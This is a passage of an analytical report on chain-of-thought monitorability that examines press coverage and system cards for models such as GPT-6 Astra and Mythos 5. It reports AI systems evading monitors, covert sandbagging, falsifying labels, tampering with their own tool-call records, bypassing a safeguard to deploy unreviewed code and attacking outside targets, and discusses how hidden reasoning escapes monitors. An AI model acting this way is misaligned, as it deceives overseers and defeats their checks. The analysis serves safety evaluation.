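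The Decoder describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, wrote "Oops", and then used it four more times. The test didn't measure whether GPT-5.2 could hide its intent, which may be easier than avoiding a word, though examples like this make it tempting to conclude that models cannot hide their intent.

Besides the warning in the table, OpenAI said in the post that the test was a proxy that might over- or underestimate controllability, and that nobody yet understood why the scores were low. It concluded only that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at present. The boldest claim in the post is in a chart caption, where OpenAI says lower controllability is "associated with higher monitorability and, therefore, higher safety". The chart shows how often models obeyed instructions and doesn't measure safety. Shivam reprinted the chart with this caption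 but left out the warning that low controllability isn't enough to guarantee monitorability.

Shivam also dropped the word "current". OpenAI wrote that no *current* frontier model it tested scored above 15.4%. Shivam wrote that all the models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored between 0.1% and about 15.4%. According to The Decoder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 36.1%. OpenAI presumably didn't count it as current because it was about a year old. The highest score matters most for a claim about what models can't do, and 36.1% isn't low. The model that Yong and colleagues trained had a lower score and could still hide a good deal from a monitor, though the two scores are only roughly comparable.

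The Decoder also has the fullest list of caveats among the press reports. It notes that the study didn't explore whether fine-tuning could increase control, a limitation that OpenAI doesn't mention in the post. Yong and colleagues studied that question in November. An earlier subheading in the article, "More training actually makes models worse at hiding their reasoning", is less careful. The evidence was that reinforcement learning made models worse at following rules, and OpenAI later found the reverse in Astra-class models.

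The Decoder and OpenAI's post both mention the company's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. OpenAI later disclosed that some graders had seen the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model it was launching that week in March. The reporters couldn't have known this at the time, and OpenAI apparently didn't either.

### What the system card left out

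In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI repeats the conjecture but drops most of the post's caveats. The passage on controllability doesn't mention that the test is a proxy, that it might underestimate the ability, or that the low scores are unexplained. It keeps the caveat that scores depend on length.

OpenAI says it measures controllability "to bound this risk", meaning the risk that models learn to obscure their reasoning when they know about a monitor. To do that, the score would have to be an upper limit on what the model can do. But OpenAI warns later in the same card, when introducing its tests of dangerous capabilities, that evaluations give only "a lower bound for potential capabilities", since better prompts or fine-tuning might bring out more. The controllability score is a lower bound for the same reason.

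OpenAI concludes that the model's better reasoning probably hasn't brought "an increased ability to obfuscate or actively shape its reasoning". It bases this on a comparison between 0.3% and 0.2% on long chains of thought. This is good evidence that the model hadn't become much better at following such rules when asked, but it is evidence about the ability to obfuscate only if following these rules is a good proxy for that ability.

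The preceding passage of the card is more cautious. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5 Thinking, though slightly more so than GPT-5.2 Thinking. After reading individual runs, it attributed much of the drop on two tests to faulty grading and said it would stop using both until it had fixed them. It still took the result as a reminder of "the fragility of CoT monitorability". OpenAI revised this passage in April, so the March reports may have been based on a different version.

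Shivam's headline instead makes OpenAI's reason for doing the study sound like the result. OpenAI did the study because evaluations could overestimate safety if agents learned to reshape their reasoning. No model lied in the study, and a model's failure to avoid a word doesn't suggest that it is about to lie. Still, readers who remembered only the headline's warning were better prepared than those who remembered only "can't" for Astra, which six months later proved far better at following rules such as avoiding a word.

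### How reporters described the position paper

Korbak and colleagues wrote in the abstract of their 2025 paper that CoT monitoring "is imperfect and allows some misbehavior to go unnoticed". Gizmodo returned to the paper in September 2026 and described CoT as a valuable but "fragile" mechanism for watching AI agents. The Next Web called monitorability "a new and fragile opportunity", the paper's subtitle, and listed what Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to report.

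Neither outlet suggested that models cannot hide their intent, and Gizmodo warned that the transcripts are "far from perfect". But both left out the paper's statement that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed. "Fragile" is a warning about the future, and a reader who knows only that word might suppose that monitoring catches all misbehaviour until it breaks down.

The bolder restatements were about what developers had promised. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that, if a report about Astra's design was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". *Astra is hard to monitor* likewise sums up the position paper as a statement signed by researchers at the top labs "saying hey, don't do things like this". The position paper contains no red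 line. It asked developers to weigh monitorability when making decisions about training and release, and accepted that some loss might be worth it. Adler may have had other commitments in mind.

### From "can evade when told to" to "hides its reasoning"

OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, that models of this class "could evade our CoT monitors under adversarial conditions", which is a claim about ability. The company explained in the next sentence that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring.

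Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reported the same day that Astra "is more likely to intentionally conceal or disguise" its reasoning. This describes a tendency, and the report doesn't mention that OpenAI had told the model to do it. Bensinger adds that Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. This is close to OpenAI's finding that Astra was caught when a secret task needed long written reasoning, but readers couldn't tell from the report that someone had assigned the secret task. The Next Web also leaves out the instruction when it says that Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor "when the model tried to evade oversight".

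OpenAI's wording made this mistake easy. "Adversarial conditions" could mean that the tester is hostile or that the model is. OpenAI also says in the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that in some cases "by simply being aware of being monitored, Astra attempts to evade monitoring". Bensinger's opening sentence, that Astra "sometimes attempts to evade human monitoring", is a fair paraphrase of that, but it leaves out the setting. Astra was attacking a decoy storage system because OpenAI had ordered it to, and it had just been told what the monitor could see.

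Zvi Mowshowitz knows the setting and still reads the result as evidence about motive. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, he argues that a model that shortens its reasoning disproportionately when it does something bad must know that the act is bad, and he calls this strong evidence of "consciousness of guilt". The behaviour suggests that Astra treats these cases differently from others, but guilt is harder to establish, because a model that took the notice about the monitor as a hint to keep quiet might behave the same way.

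Another detail changed in two steps. OpenAI wrote that "simply informing the model that a CoT monitor is present" could lead it to shorten its reasoning. Gizmodo introduced the finding by saying that Astra changed its note-taking "when it knew it was being graded". Three days after the launch, Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) told Spanish-speaking readers that the model changes how it reasons when it *detects* that it is being evaluated. Working out unaided that it is in a test would be a much more significant ability than responding to being told about a monitor, and would cast doubt on nearly every result in the system card. This experiment didn't measure evaluation awareness, though it is a real concern with Astra. Both outlets also printed OpenAI's sentence, so an attentive reader could spot the difference.

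Some reporters kept the qualification. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* separates the runs in which OpenAI only mentioned the monitor from those in which it told Astra to evade it, and says the results don't mean that Astra routinely deceives users. It also reports that a few successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no chain of thought, only tool calls. A monitor that reads only the reasoning has nothing to check in those runs, but "disguise" seems like the wrong word for them because the model wrote no reasoning to disguise.

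Webtekno, a Turkish technology site, said the findings don't mean Astra can easily fool monitoring systems, and that the issue is more that it writes less reasoning on some tasks. This rightly corrects the idea that Astra habitually deceives its monitors, but it understates what the model can do. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag covertly, monitors that read only its reasoning missed most of the sandbagging.

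### Pachocki and Greenblatt on Astra

Part of the confusion came from a separate argument about Astra's design. Two days before the launch, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, the looping technique that lets a model do more computation before it writes each word. In the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, The Information said that such models would "reveal less of their 'thinking'", but that this wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself.

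Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, responded on X that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Gizmodo quoted that sentence. Greenblatt went on to say that the details weren't public, that the amount of looping seemed limited, and that Astra would therefore still rely on written reasoning, though less than before. His biggest concern was that developers would scale the technique up until models reasoned almost entirely without words. Infobae wrongly attributed the "worst development" remark to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In its article, he appeared to condemn his own company's model and then, in the next paragraph, to call the report that prompted the remark confused.

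Pachocki wrote that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This changed some minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news "very bad if true", wrote afterwards that the architecture was "less bad than I assumed".

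Three days after the launch, Pachocki wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself out of training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any. Pachocki again argued for leaving the chain of thought ungraded, but added that this doesn't teach a model to write down bad tendencies that it can act on without a chain of thought. The news reports above leave out this limit.

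Greenblatt and Pachocki therefore agreed on more than the headlines implied. Both thought that Astra still needed written reasoning and worried about what would come next. They disagreed about how much the design mattered, since Pachocki attributed the decline to causes that would have operated without it. Greenblatt also called it "extremely concerning" that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems without writing out its reasoning, according to The Next Web. That concern is about how little Astra needs to write, not whether it tries to hide its intent.

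Kahn is careful on this point, reporting that several experts were alarmed less by Astra than by the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. But the report's technical explanation of looped models is wrong to claim that "The only natural language output of the model is the final answer". A looped model still writes a token after each set of loops, and both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute read Astra's chains of thought.

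Reporters had little to check these claims against, because OpenAI hadn't published the design. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how much reasoning their architectures let a model do without writing it down, and that outsiders verify these disclosures.

### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors of the 2025 position paper, and Korbak also co-wrote the March post with "and that's good" in its title. The three published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. In passages quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, they write that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading" and that the industry doesn't yet know how to develop and deploy models safely if it can't monitor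 them. They argue that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.

The letter recommends that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve the monitorability of its frontier models, and continue to support open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. Mowshowitz reprints these recommendations in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

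These passages describe a trend in what monitors can see. Understanding AI restates the researchers' concern as a fear that OpenAI "might be giving its models a new capacity to conceal their thinking". It also says The Information had reported that Astra "could hide its thinking in unprecedented ways", but the original said "reveal less". The restatement has some basis, since a model that can do more without writing may well be able to conceal things more easily. But it describes as concealment what may only be shorter written reasoning.

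The researchers and OpenAI disagree about the dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job, but he believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email, and that she had reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny being The Information's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

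In a statement on 9 October, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It mentioned a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" without saying what it was, and denied that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* later reported that OpenAI had suspected them of leaking details of its model designs, and that its security officers had found disappearing messages switched on in some of their chats with an outside researcher. Disappearing messages are compatible with either a leak or ordinary caution, and OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would settle which it was.

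OpenAI said it agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". It did not say in the statement how much further monitorability could fall before the company would stop.

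## What system cards infer from readable reasoning

Most of the coverage of Astra traced back to OpenAI's system card. In the section on monitorability, OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less to a monitor than its predecessor's did. In the section on alignment, it relies on the same kind of reasoning to measure misbehavior, and finds that Astra misbehaves less often. Part of that improvement could come from a change in what the monitor can detect.

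### "Not seen" and "not able"

A model might do its reasoning for a task in text that appears to be about something else. This would be a form of steganography, which means hiding one message inside another, and a monitor could read every word without learning what the model was doing. OpenAI discusses this possibility in four places in the card, with the strongest wording in the sections that fewer people read.

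| Place in the card | Wording | Level of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety overview | "We have not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning" | 3, for the tests OpenAI ran |
| Start of the monitorability section | Evaluations "indicate Astra is not able to perform steganographic CoT reasoning" | 4, for this way of hiding |
| Start of the section on evading monitors | The model "doesn't seem to be able to hide such reasoning" | 4, softened by "seem" |
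| Report of the maths test | Results "suggest that GPT-6 Astra does not have the ability" | 4, softened by "suggest" |

In the most directly relevant test, OpenAI asked Astra to solve maths problems in secret while writing software. A monitor caught it every time, which supports the overview's wording well. The test may also show a limit, because Astra did solve the problems and OpenAI had told it to hide the work.

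The maths test doesn't show that Astra can't hide such reasoning. The monitor was told to look for any irrelevant maths, which ought to stand out in a coding task. Yet OpenAI concludes that Astra probably couldn't do complex misaligned reasoning "without being detected by our misalignment monitors", which look for misconduct in general, without such a precise hint. OpenAI also doesn't describe any attempt to train Astra to hide its reasoning, although Yong and colleagues needed only fairly ordinary training to make a smaller model reveal much less. The test therefore supports a level 3 claim about one kind of task.

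The overview could also mislead in the other direction, because someone who read only that part might suppose that Astra's written reasoning always has something to do with its task. The overview defines steganography as hiding reasoning within "ordinary and seemingly unrelated text", and only the later sections add that the hidden reasoning must be "loadbearing". In an example from the controllability tests, OpenAI asked three models a trivia question and told them to think about anything else. Astra filled its chain of thought with a description of a quiet room and still answered correctly. OpenAI doesn't count this as steganography, because the question needed no written reasoning and the description didn't help Astra answer it.

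OpenAI infers from the maths test that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no chain of thought. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, Zvi Mowshowitz illustrates his objection to this inference with a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook. The revolutionary can't write down the plot, but he can still use the notebook for train times and the price of eggs. Mowshowitz adds that maths is unusually hard to do in one's head, and takes the result mainly as evidence against steganography that works consistently. He guesses that Astra couldn't start using steganography unaided, but could learn to if training rewarded each small step.

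OpenAI's card partly answers Mowshowitz, though it wasn't written in reply to him. The revolutionary eventually has to act, and OpenAI says that highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing any reasoning. But monitoring actions helps little against sandbagging, such as deliberately poor safety research. Tomek Korbak, who was still at OpenAI when Astra came out, summarised the finding more carefully than the monitorability section does. In a post that *Astra is hard to monitor* reprints, he wrote that he and his colleagues "didn't find evidence" of successful evasion on tasks Astra couldn't do without a chain of thought.

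### Fewer flags, or less to see?

The overview's main figure for Astra's better alignment comes from a simulation of ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one, while another language model simulated their tools' responses. A monitor then graded each new turn for misalignment, from severity 0 to 4.

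Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received a flag at that level.

OpenAI says it determined misalignment "by judging the model's chain of thought". It doesn't make clear whether the monitor could also see the models' tool calls, as its production monitor can. In the overview, OpenAI reports that flags roughly halved but doesn't mention how it judged them. It reports the drop in monitorability two items later, without connecting it to the fall in flags.

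The zero-flag formula applies here because the monitor raised no severity 4 flags in 54,218 tasks. The upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the product of 54,218 and the monitor's recall. OpenAI gives no recall figure for the simulation, so the values below come from other tests. The first two are from an earlier check of OpenAI's severity classifier, which Mowshowitz describes in *GPT 5.5*. The classifier caught 20 of 21 clear severity 3 cases, but only 69% after OpenAI widened the set to 63 borderline ones. The other two are from the tests in which OpenAI told Astra to sandbag covertly.

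| Recall | Source of the value | Upper limit on the rate | Equivalent number of tasks in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Clear cases, earlier classifier | 0.006% | 3 |
| 69% | With borderline cases, earlier classifier | 0.008% | 4 |
| 11% | Covert sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | 0.05% | 27 |
| 2.1% | Covert sandbagging on coding tasks | 0.26% | 143 |

The table shows how much the reassurance depends on a quantity that OpenAI doesn't report. Its figures don't estimate how often Astra has a hidden plan, and the true number may well be zero. The higher recall values come from cases that reviewers had recognised, and severity 4 depends on the model's intent, which a model with a hidden plan would leave out of its reasoning. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the earlier check. In his reading, the classifier catches flagrant misbehaviour of the expected kinds and could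 miss the rest.

The formula also assumes that a plan had a chance to appear. Each model produced only the last turn of an existing conversation, so a plan that needed several turns of preparation would have had little chance to appear. OpenAI says its monitor has assigned severity 4 only by mistake or in staged tests.

The comparison at severity 3 is sturdier, because it has some flags to compare. If the monitor's recall was the same for both models, Astra misbehaved 53% less often. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases and 70% of Astra's, the real reduction would be about 40%. For the two models to have misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have had to catch only 42% of Astra's. (This ignores false alarms and chance. With so few flags, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 30% to 69% for the reduction.)

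A drop in recall from 90% to 42% seems too large for this kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged turns, and in each the misbehaviour is visible in the model's actions. In one, it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it altered a safeguard so it could deploy unreviewed code. A monitor that saw the tool calls could catch these even if the reasoning were blank. A large drop is more plausible if the monitor saw only the reasoning, since Astra writes less reasoning and more often writes almost none.

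Less visible reasoning could also reduce false alarms. In a different test, OpenAI found that the monitor had wrongly flagged some of Sol's honest runs because Sol's long reasoning mentioned temporary hacks and shortcuts that it later undid. If this also happened in the simulation, some of Sol's 73 flags were mistakes that a model with shorter visible reasoning would have avoided.

Milder misbehaviour is harder to compare. The monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's turns at severity 1 or 2, against 19.46% of Sol's, a reduction of 30%. A drop in the monitor's recall from 90% to 63% would produce the same reduction even if both models misbehaved equally often. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty fell, and a monitor usually has to compare a model's reasoning with what it tells the user to detect either. But flags for exfiltration, which involves sending data out, also fell, while flags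 for searching for credentials rose, so no simple explanation based on visibility fits every category.

OpenAI considered whether the models had noticed the simulation. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. After excluding every task where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer severity 3 flags for Astra. This check again depends on the model writing down what it suspects. OpenAI puts more weight on a test in which Sol had to pick the real transcript out of a pair, and chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A score of 50% would mean Sol couldn't tell them apart, so the simulation was fairly realistic, at least to Sol.

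### Tests that don't depend on reading the reasoning

Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. This is only mildly reassuring, because part of the difference arose because Astra hid things clumsily and the monitor made mistakes about Sol.

The better evidence comes from tests that researchers can score by looking at what the model did.

| What the model did in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
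|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a decoy during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the rules on asking for confirmation that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |

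OpenAI built the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model on them. Less visible reasoning doesn't explain why outcomes such as unauthorised purchases fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. These results make it likely that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol in similar situations. They also support the direction of the simulation's result, though not necessarily the exact figure of 53%. Mowshowitz argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that the decline in monitorability invalidates some of the card's key alignment results. He doesn't apply this argument to the claims about behaviour, though he has other objections to them.

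One of the results he has in mind comes from the decoy test, where 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about other agents and the chance of reaching them, compared with under 4% of Astra's. OpenAI measured this by examining the models' reasoning. A model that had the same thoughts but wrote fewer of them down would also score lower, so the drop is weak evidence that what Astra considers has changed.

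The behavioural tests also have limits. OpenAI says the decoy test involved only two planted services and "provides limited evidence about other tasks". The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be open by accident, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often wrote that the setting might be simulated, but the institute declined to infer that it would behave better in a real one. The institute noted that models from other developers had wrongly called real environments simulated before causing security incidents.

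OpenAI bases its case for releasing Astra despite its lower monitorability on these alignment results, saying that Astra's greater respect for restrictions makes the company confident in deploying it. OpenAI argues from how Astra tends to behave, and never claims that the model is unable to hide its intent in general. The argument is partly circular because some of the alignment evidence comes from reading the chain of thought, but not wholly, because there are also behavioural results. OpenAI also promises not to let monitoring weaken past a certain point, which it doesn't specify, unless it finds other ways to show that a model's alignment holds in new situations.

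### Apollo's caveat and the September corrections

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had access to a nearly final version of Astra for three days and could read its chain of thought on two of them. In one simulated task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained the harm false labels would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

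False labels can be identified from the record, so recall is hardly an issue here. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.015%, which is much firmer than any limit on hidden plans that the Codex simulation can provide. Apollo nevertheless believes that the low rates of misbehaviour it found "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". It cites the short testing period and how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested, which was in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Both percentages count only the suspicions that Astra wrote down. If a model behaves well because it believes it is being tested, even a perfect record with perfect detection is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

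OpenAI published this caveat in the same card as its claim that Astra is better aligned. The two can be partly reconciled, since OpenAI ran many more kinds of test and its Codex simulation prompted far fewer signs of suspicion. But the caveat still matters for OpenAI's own staged tests, especially those where Astra's failure rate was zero.

On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI revised the alignment section. Besides the warning quoted earlier about the absence of observed failures, it clarified which tests it had built after training and said it hadn't made decoy training environments to target the decoy test. It also rewrote the section on metagaming, its term for a model's reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it, and removed a chart it found confusing. OpenAI now stresses that it measures only *verbalized* metagaming, which appears in the chain of thought. It also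 warns there that such reasoning "may not remain legibly verbalized in the chain of thought".

These changes replace the card's claim that the model seldom thinks this with a claim that it seldom writes this, which is what the evidence supports. The change log lists no similar clarification for the counts of 34 and 73. In the card's overview, the item on alignment now ends by mentioning the limits that evaluation awareness introduces. The separate overview page that OpenAI published at launch has no such sentence, so anyone who reads only that page still sees the halved flags without the qualification.

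### How Anthropic uses its models' reasoning

Anthropic has made a more explicit claim of inability than OpenAI did. One of the main claims in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is headed "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment". The claim covers more than the chain of thought, since a model could undermine an assessment in other ways. The first support Anthropic lists is the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, so the claim doesn't rest only on readable transcripts. Even if this kind of argument is sound for one model, it can fail for a more reliable successor.

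By April 2026, Anthropic had a different approach to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists "opaque reasoning" and "secret keeping" among the capabilities relevant to risk, in a different part of the document from the evidence about training. This separates what the model can do from what its ordinary transcripts look like, and so avoids inferring from readable reasoning that the model can't hide its intent. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, likewise refers to the model's *observed* covert capabilities, which limits the claim to what the tests brought out.

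Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Anthropic also analyzed the model's internal activity, which indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The card acknowledges that the model doesn't always state its awareness of being tested or its reasoning about grading. This is direct evidence that the chain of thought is incomplete even when nobody has asked the model to hide anything.

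*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, criticizes monitoring that relies on text on the same grounds. It adds that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that Anthropic is more confident in some of its verdicts than its methods justify, but it does not show that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

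Anthropic most clearly declines to take reasoning at face value in its account of several cybersecurity incidents. During one test, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In its readable chain of thought, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic says there was clear evidence that the model was on the real internet, and describes a tendency to disregard or misinterpret such evidence. A monitor that accepted the model's explanation might have treated the upload as harmless. The transcript cannot show whether the reasoning was faithful, that is, whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote.

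These incidents led Anthropic to raise its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. Its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the risk at "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Anthropic explains this more fully in its August 2026 risk report, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes as a 186-page document that sets out a formal model of the risk. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic acknowledges that its own arguments probably still support "very low". If so, Anthropic raised the rating to allow for the chance that its arguments had missed something. OpenAI made no comparable change to its headline claim when it reported that Astra had become harder to monitor.

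The August report also weakens any assurance that depends on the reasoning not having been graded in training. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a section on chains of thought exposed to grading pressure. Webull, an online brokerage that also carries news, puts the exposure at 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic calls a lower bound, and says new controls should bring it below 0.1%. Readable reasoning also helps only if someone reads it in time. Webull describes a case in which Claude agents refused parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

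### Google and the Hugging Face investigators

Google DeepMind was more restrained when it described Gemini 4 Argon as legible and free of *spontaneous* obfuscation. Legibility is a level 2 claim. The absence of spontaneous obfuscation is a claim about propensity, and it leaves open what Gemini might do if someone asked it to hide something. Google DeepMind therefore avoids inferring that the model cannot hide its intent, but quoting the description without "spontaneous" would bring that inference back.

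METR and Redwood Research used the chain of thought for a different purpose when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They already knew from the break-in that the agents had misbehaved, and they wanted to find out how and why. In such a case, a monitor's recall matters less than whether the agents' written reasoning was honest and complete.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood says, in comments that *Astra is hard to monitor* reprints, that the investigators were "heavily reliant on chain-of-thought". Some of the agents had tampered with the records of their own tool calls, so the investigators couldn't rely on those records alone, and the written reasoning helped them work out what had happened. Greenblatt thinks agents capable of extensive unwritten reasoning could have constructed a false account that was much harder to see through. Alex Mallen doubts the two organisations could have found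 half of what they found without the written reasoning.

They reasonably relied on those agents' reasoning, which contained much incriminating material. An admission in a transcript is useful evidence no matter what the model can hide. But if the reasoning shows no sign of a further motive, investigators can rule that motive out only by assuming that the agents would have written it down. METR was careful about a similar assumption in 2025. It had found that scheming models wrote out their plans, but it declined to extend that finding to models with subtler goals.

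### What the EU code requires

Developers publish system cards largely on their own terms. Those that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time a model goes on the European market. According to The Next Web, the report must cover the developer's evaluations, its safety measures and any reports from external evaluators. OpenAI has signed the full code. The Next Web describes this requirement as a formal version of what the 2025 position paper requested, since a developer that tests monitorability now has to report the results to a regulator.

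Each report must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that outsiders can judge the work. Random samples are better than the striking excerpts developers usually publish, and five may be enough to show that a test was unrealistic or that its grader made mistakes. But five are far too few to check how often a behavior occurs. If the Codex simulation were one of the evaluations, five random samples of Astra's turns would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of its 34 serious flags.

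The Next Web says that once a model stops writing out its reasoning, only its inputs and outputs remain. If "outputs" means only answers and actions, the samples sent to the AI Office would leave out the chain of thought even when the model wrote one. The office could then receive a verdict that OpenAI reached by reading Astra's reasoning, but samples that omit that reasoning.

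## Which safety arguments need which evidence

How much a regulator loses by not seeing a model's reasoning depends on what the developer uses that reasoning to argue. In safety-critical industries, engineers set out such arguments in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. "Acceptably" allows for some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, and says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development matters here because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

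An argument that uses the chain of thought also needs a premise about what the chain of thought would reveal. Some of these premises are much harder to support than others.

| Safety argument | What it assumes about the chain of thought | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| This training task has a fault, or this agent cheated | The text describes something that people can check | One readable transcript |
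| One model openly misbehaves less often than another | The monitor catches the same share of both models' cases, or a known share of each | Recall measured for each model on open cases |
| An incident happened in this way and for these reasons | The agents wrote honestly about what they were doing | Readable transcripts, compared with other records |
| The transcripts are clean, so the model has no hidden aim | A hidden aim would have shown | A tested limit on the ability to conceal |
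| A low score on a dangerous-capability test is genuine | Deliberate failure would have shown | A tested limit on the ability to conceal, or a test that doesn't rely on the model's cooperation |
| The monitor will stop a model that tries to evade it | Recall stays high during evasion | Staged attempts by a model with a reason to evade |
| The model won't cause harms that need no written reasoning | Nothing | Actions, outcomes or internal activations |

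### Finding faults and comparing rates

A developer looking for a fault needs only one transcript that points to it. If the leap-year agent writes that the test checks three dates, the developer can open the test and count them. The fault is real whether or not the agent could have hidden its shortcut. According to Infobae, OpenAI says following the chain of thought helped it correct alignment problems in earlier models.

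ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that led to the Hugging Face attack, had faulty tasks. Each task asks an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and capture a piece of data called a flag. One agent concluded from the program's code that its assigned weakness couldn't reveal the flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. An engineer can check a complaint like this agent's without trusting the agent.

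This method finds only the faults that agents mention, so finding none doesn't show that the tasks are sound. It may also become less effective as repairs leave only the loopholes that the monitor misses.

Comparing rates is harder because the result depends on how many cases the monitor misses. In Duzan and Stickland's tests, monitors caught 16% of cases where a passing remark swayed a choice between two options, and 93% of cases where it swayed a coding decision. If such remarks swayed a model in 10% of its runs on both tasks, the monitor would flag 1.6% of the choice runs and 9.3% of the coding runs. The model would then seem to be swayed almost six times as often when coding.

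A developer who knows the recall for each task can correct for missed cases by dividing the flag rate by the recall. But the correction is rough when recall is low. If the developer knows only that recall on the choices is between 10% and 25%, a flag rate of 1.6% could mean a true rate between 6.4% and 16%. The same goes for comparing two models, particularly when one writes much less than the other. Because the developer measures recall on open cases, the corrected rate covers only open misbehaviour.

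### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

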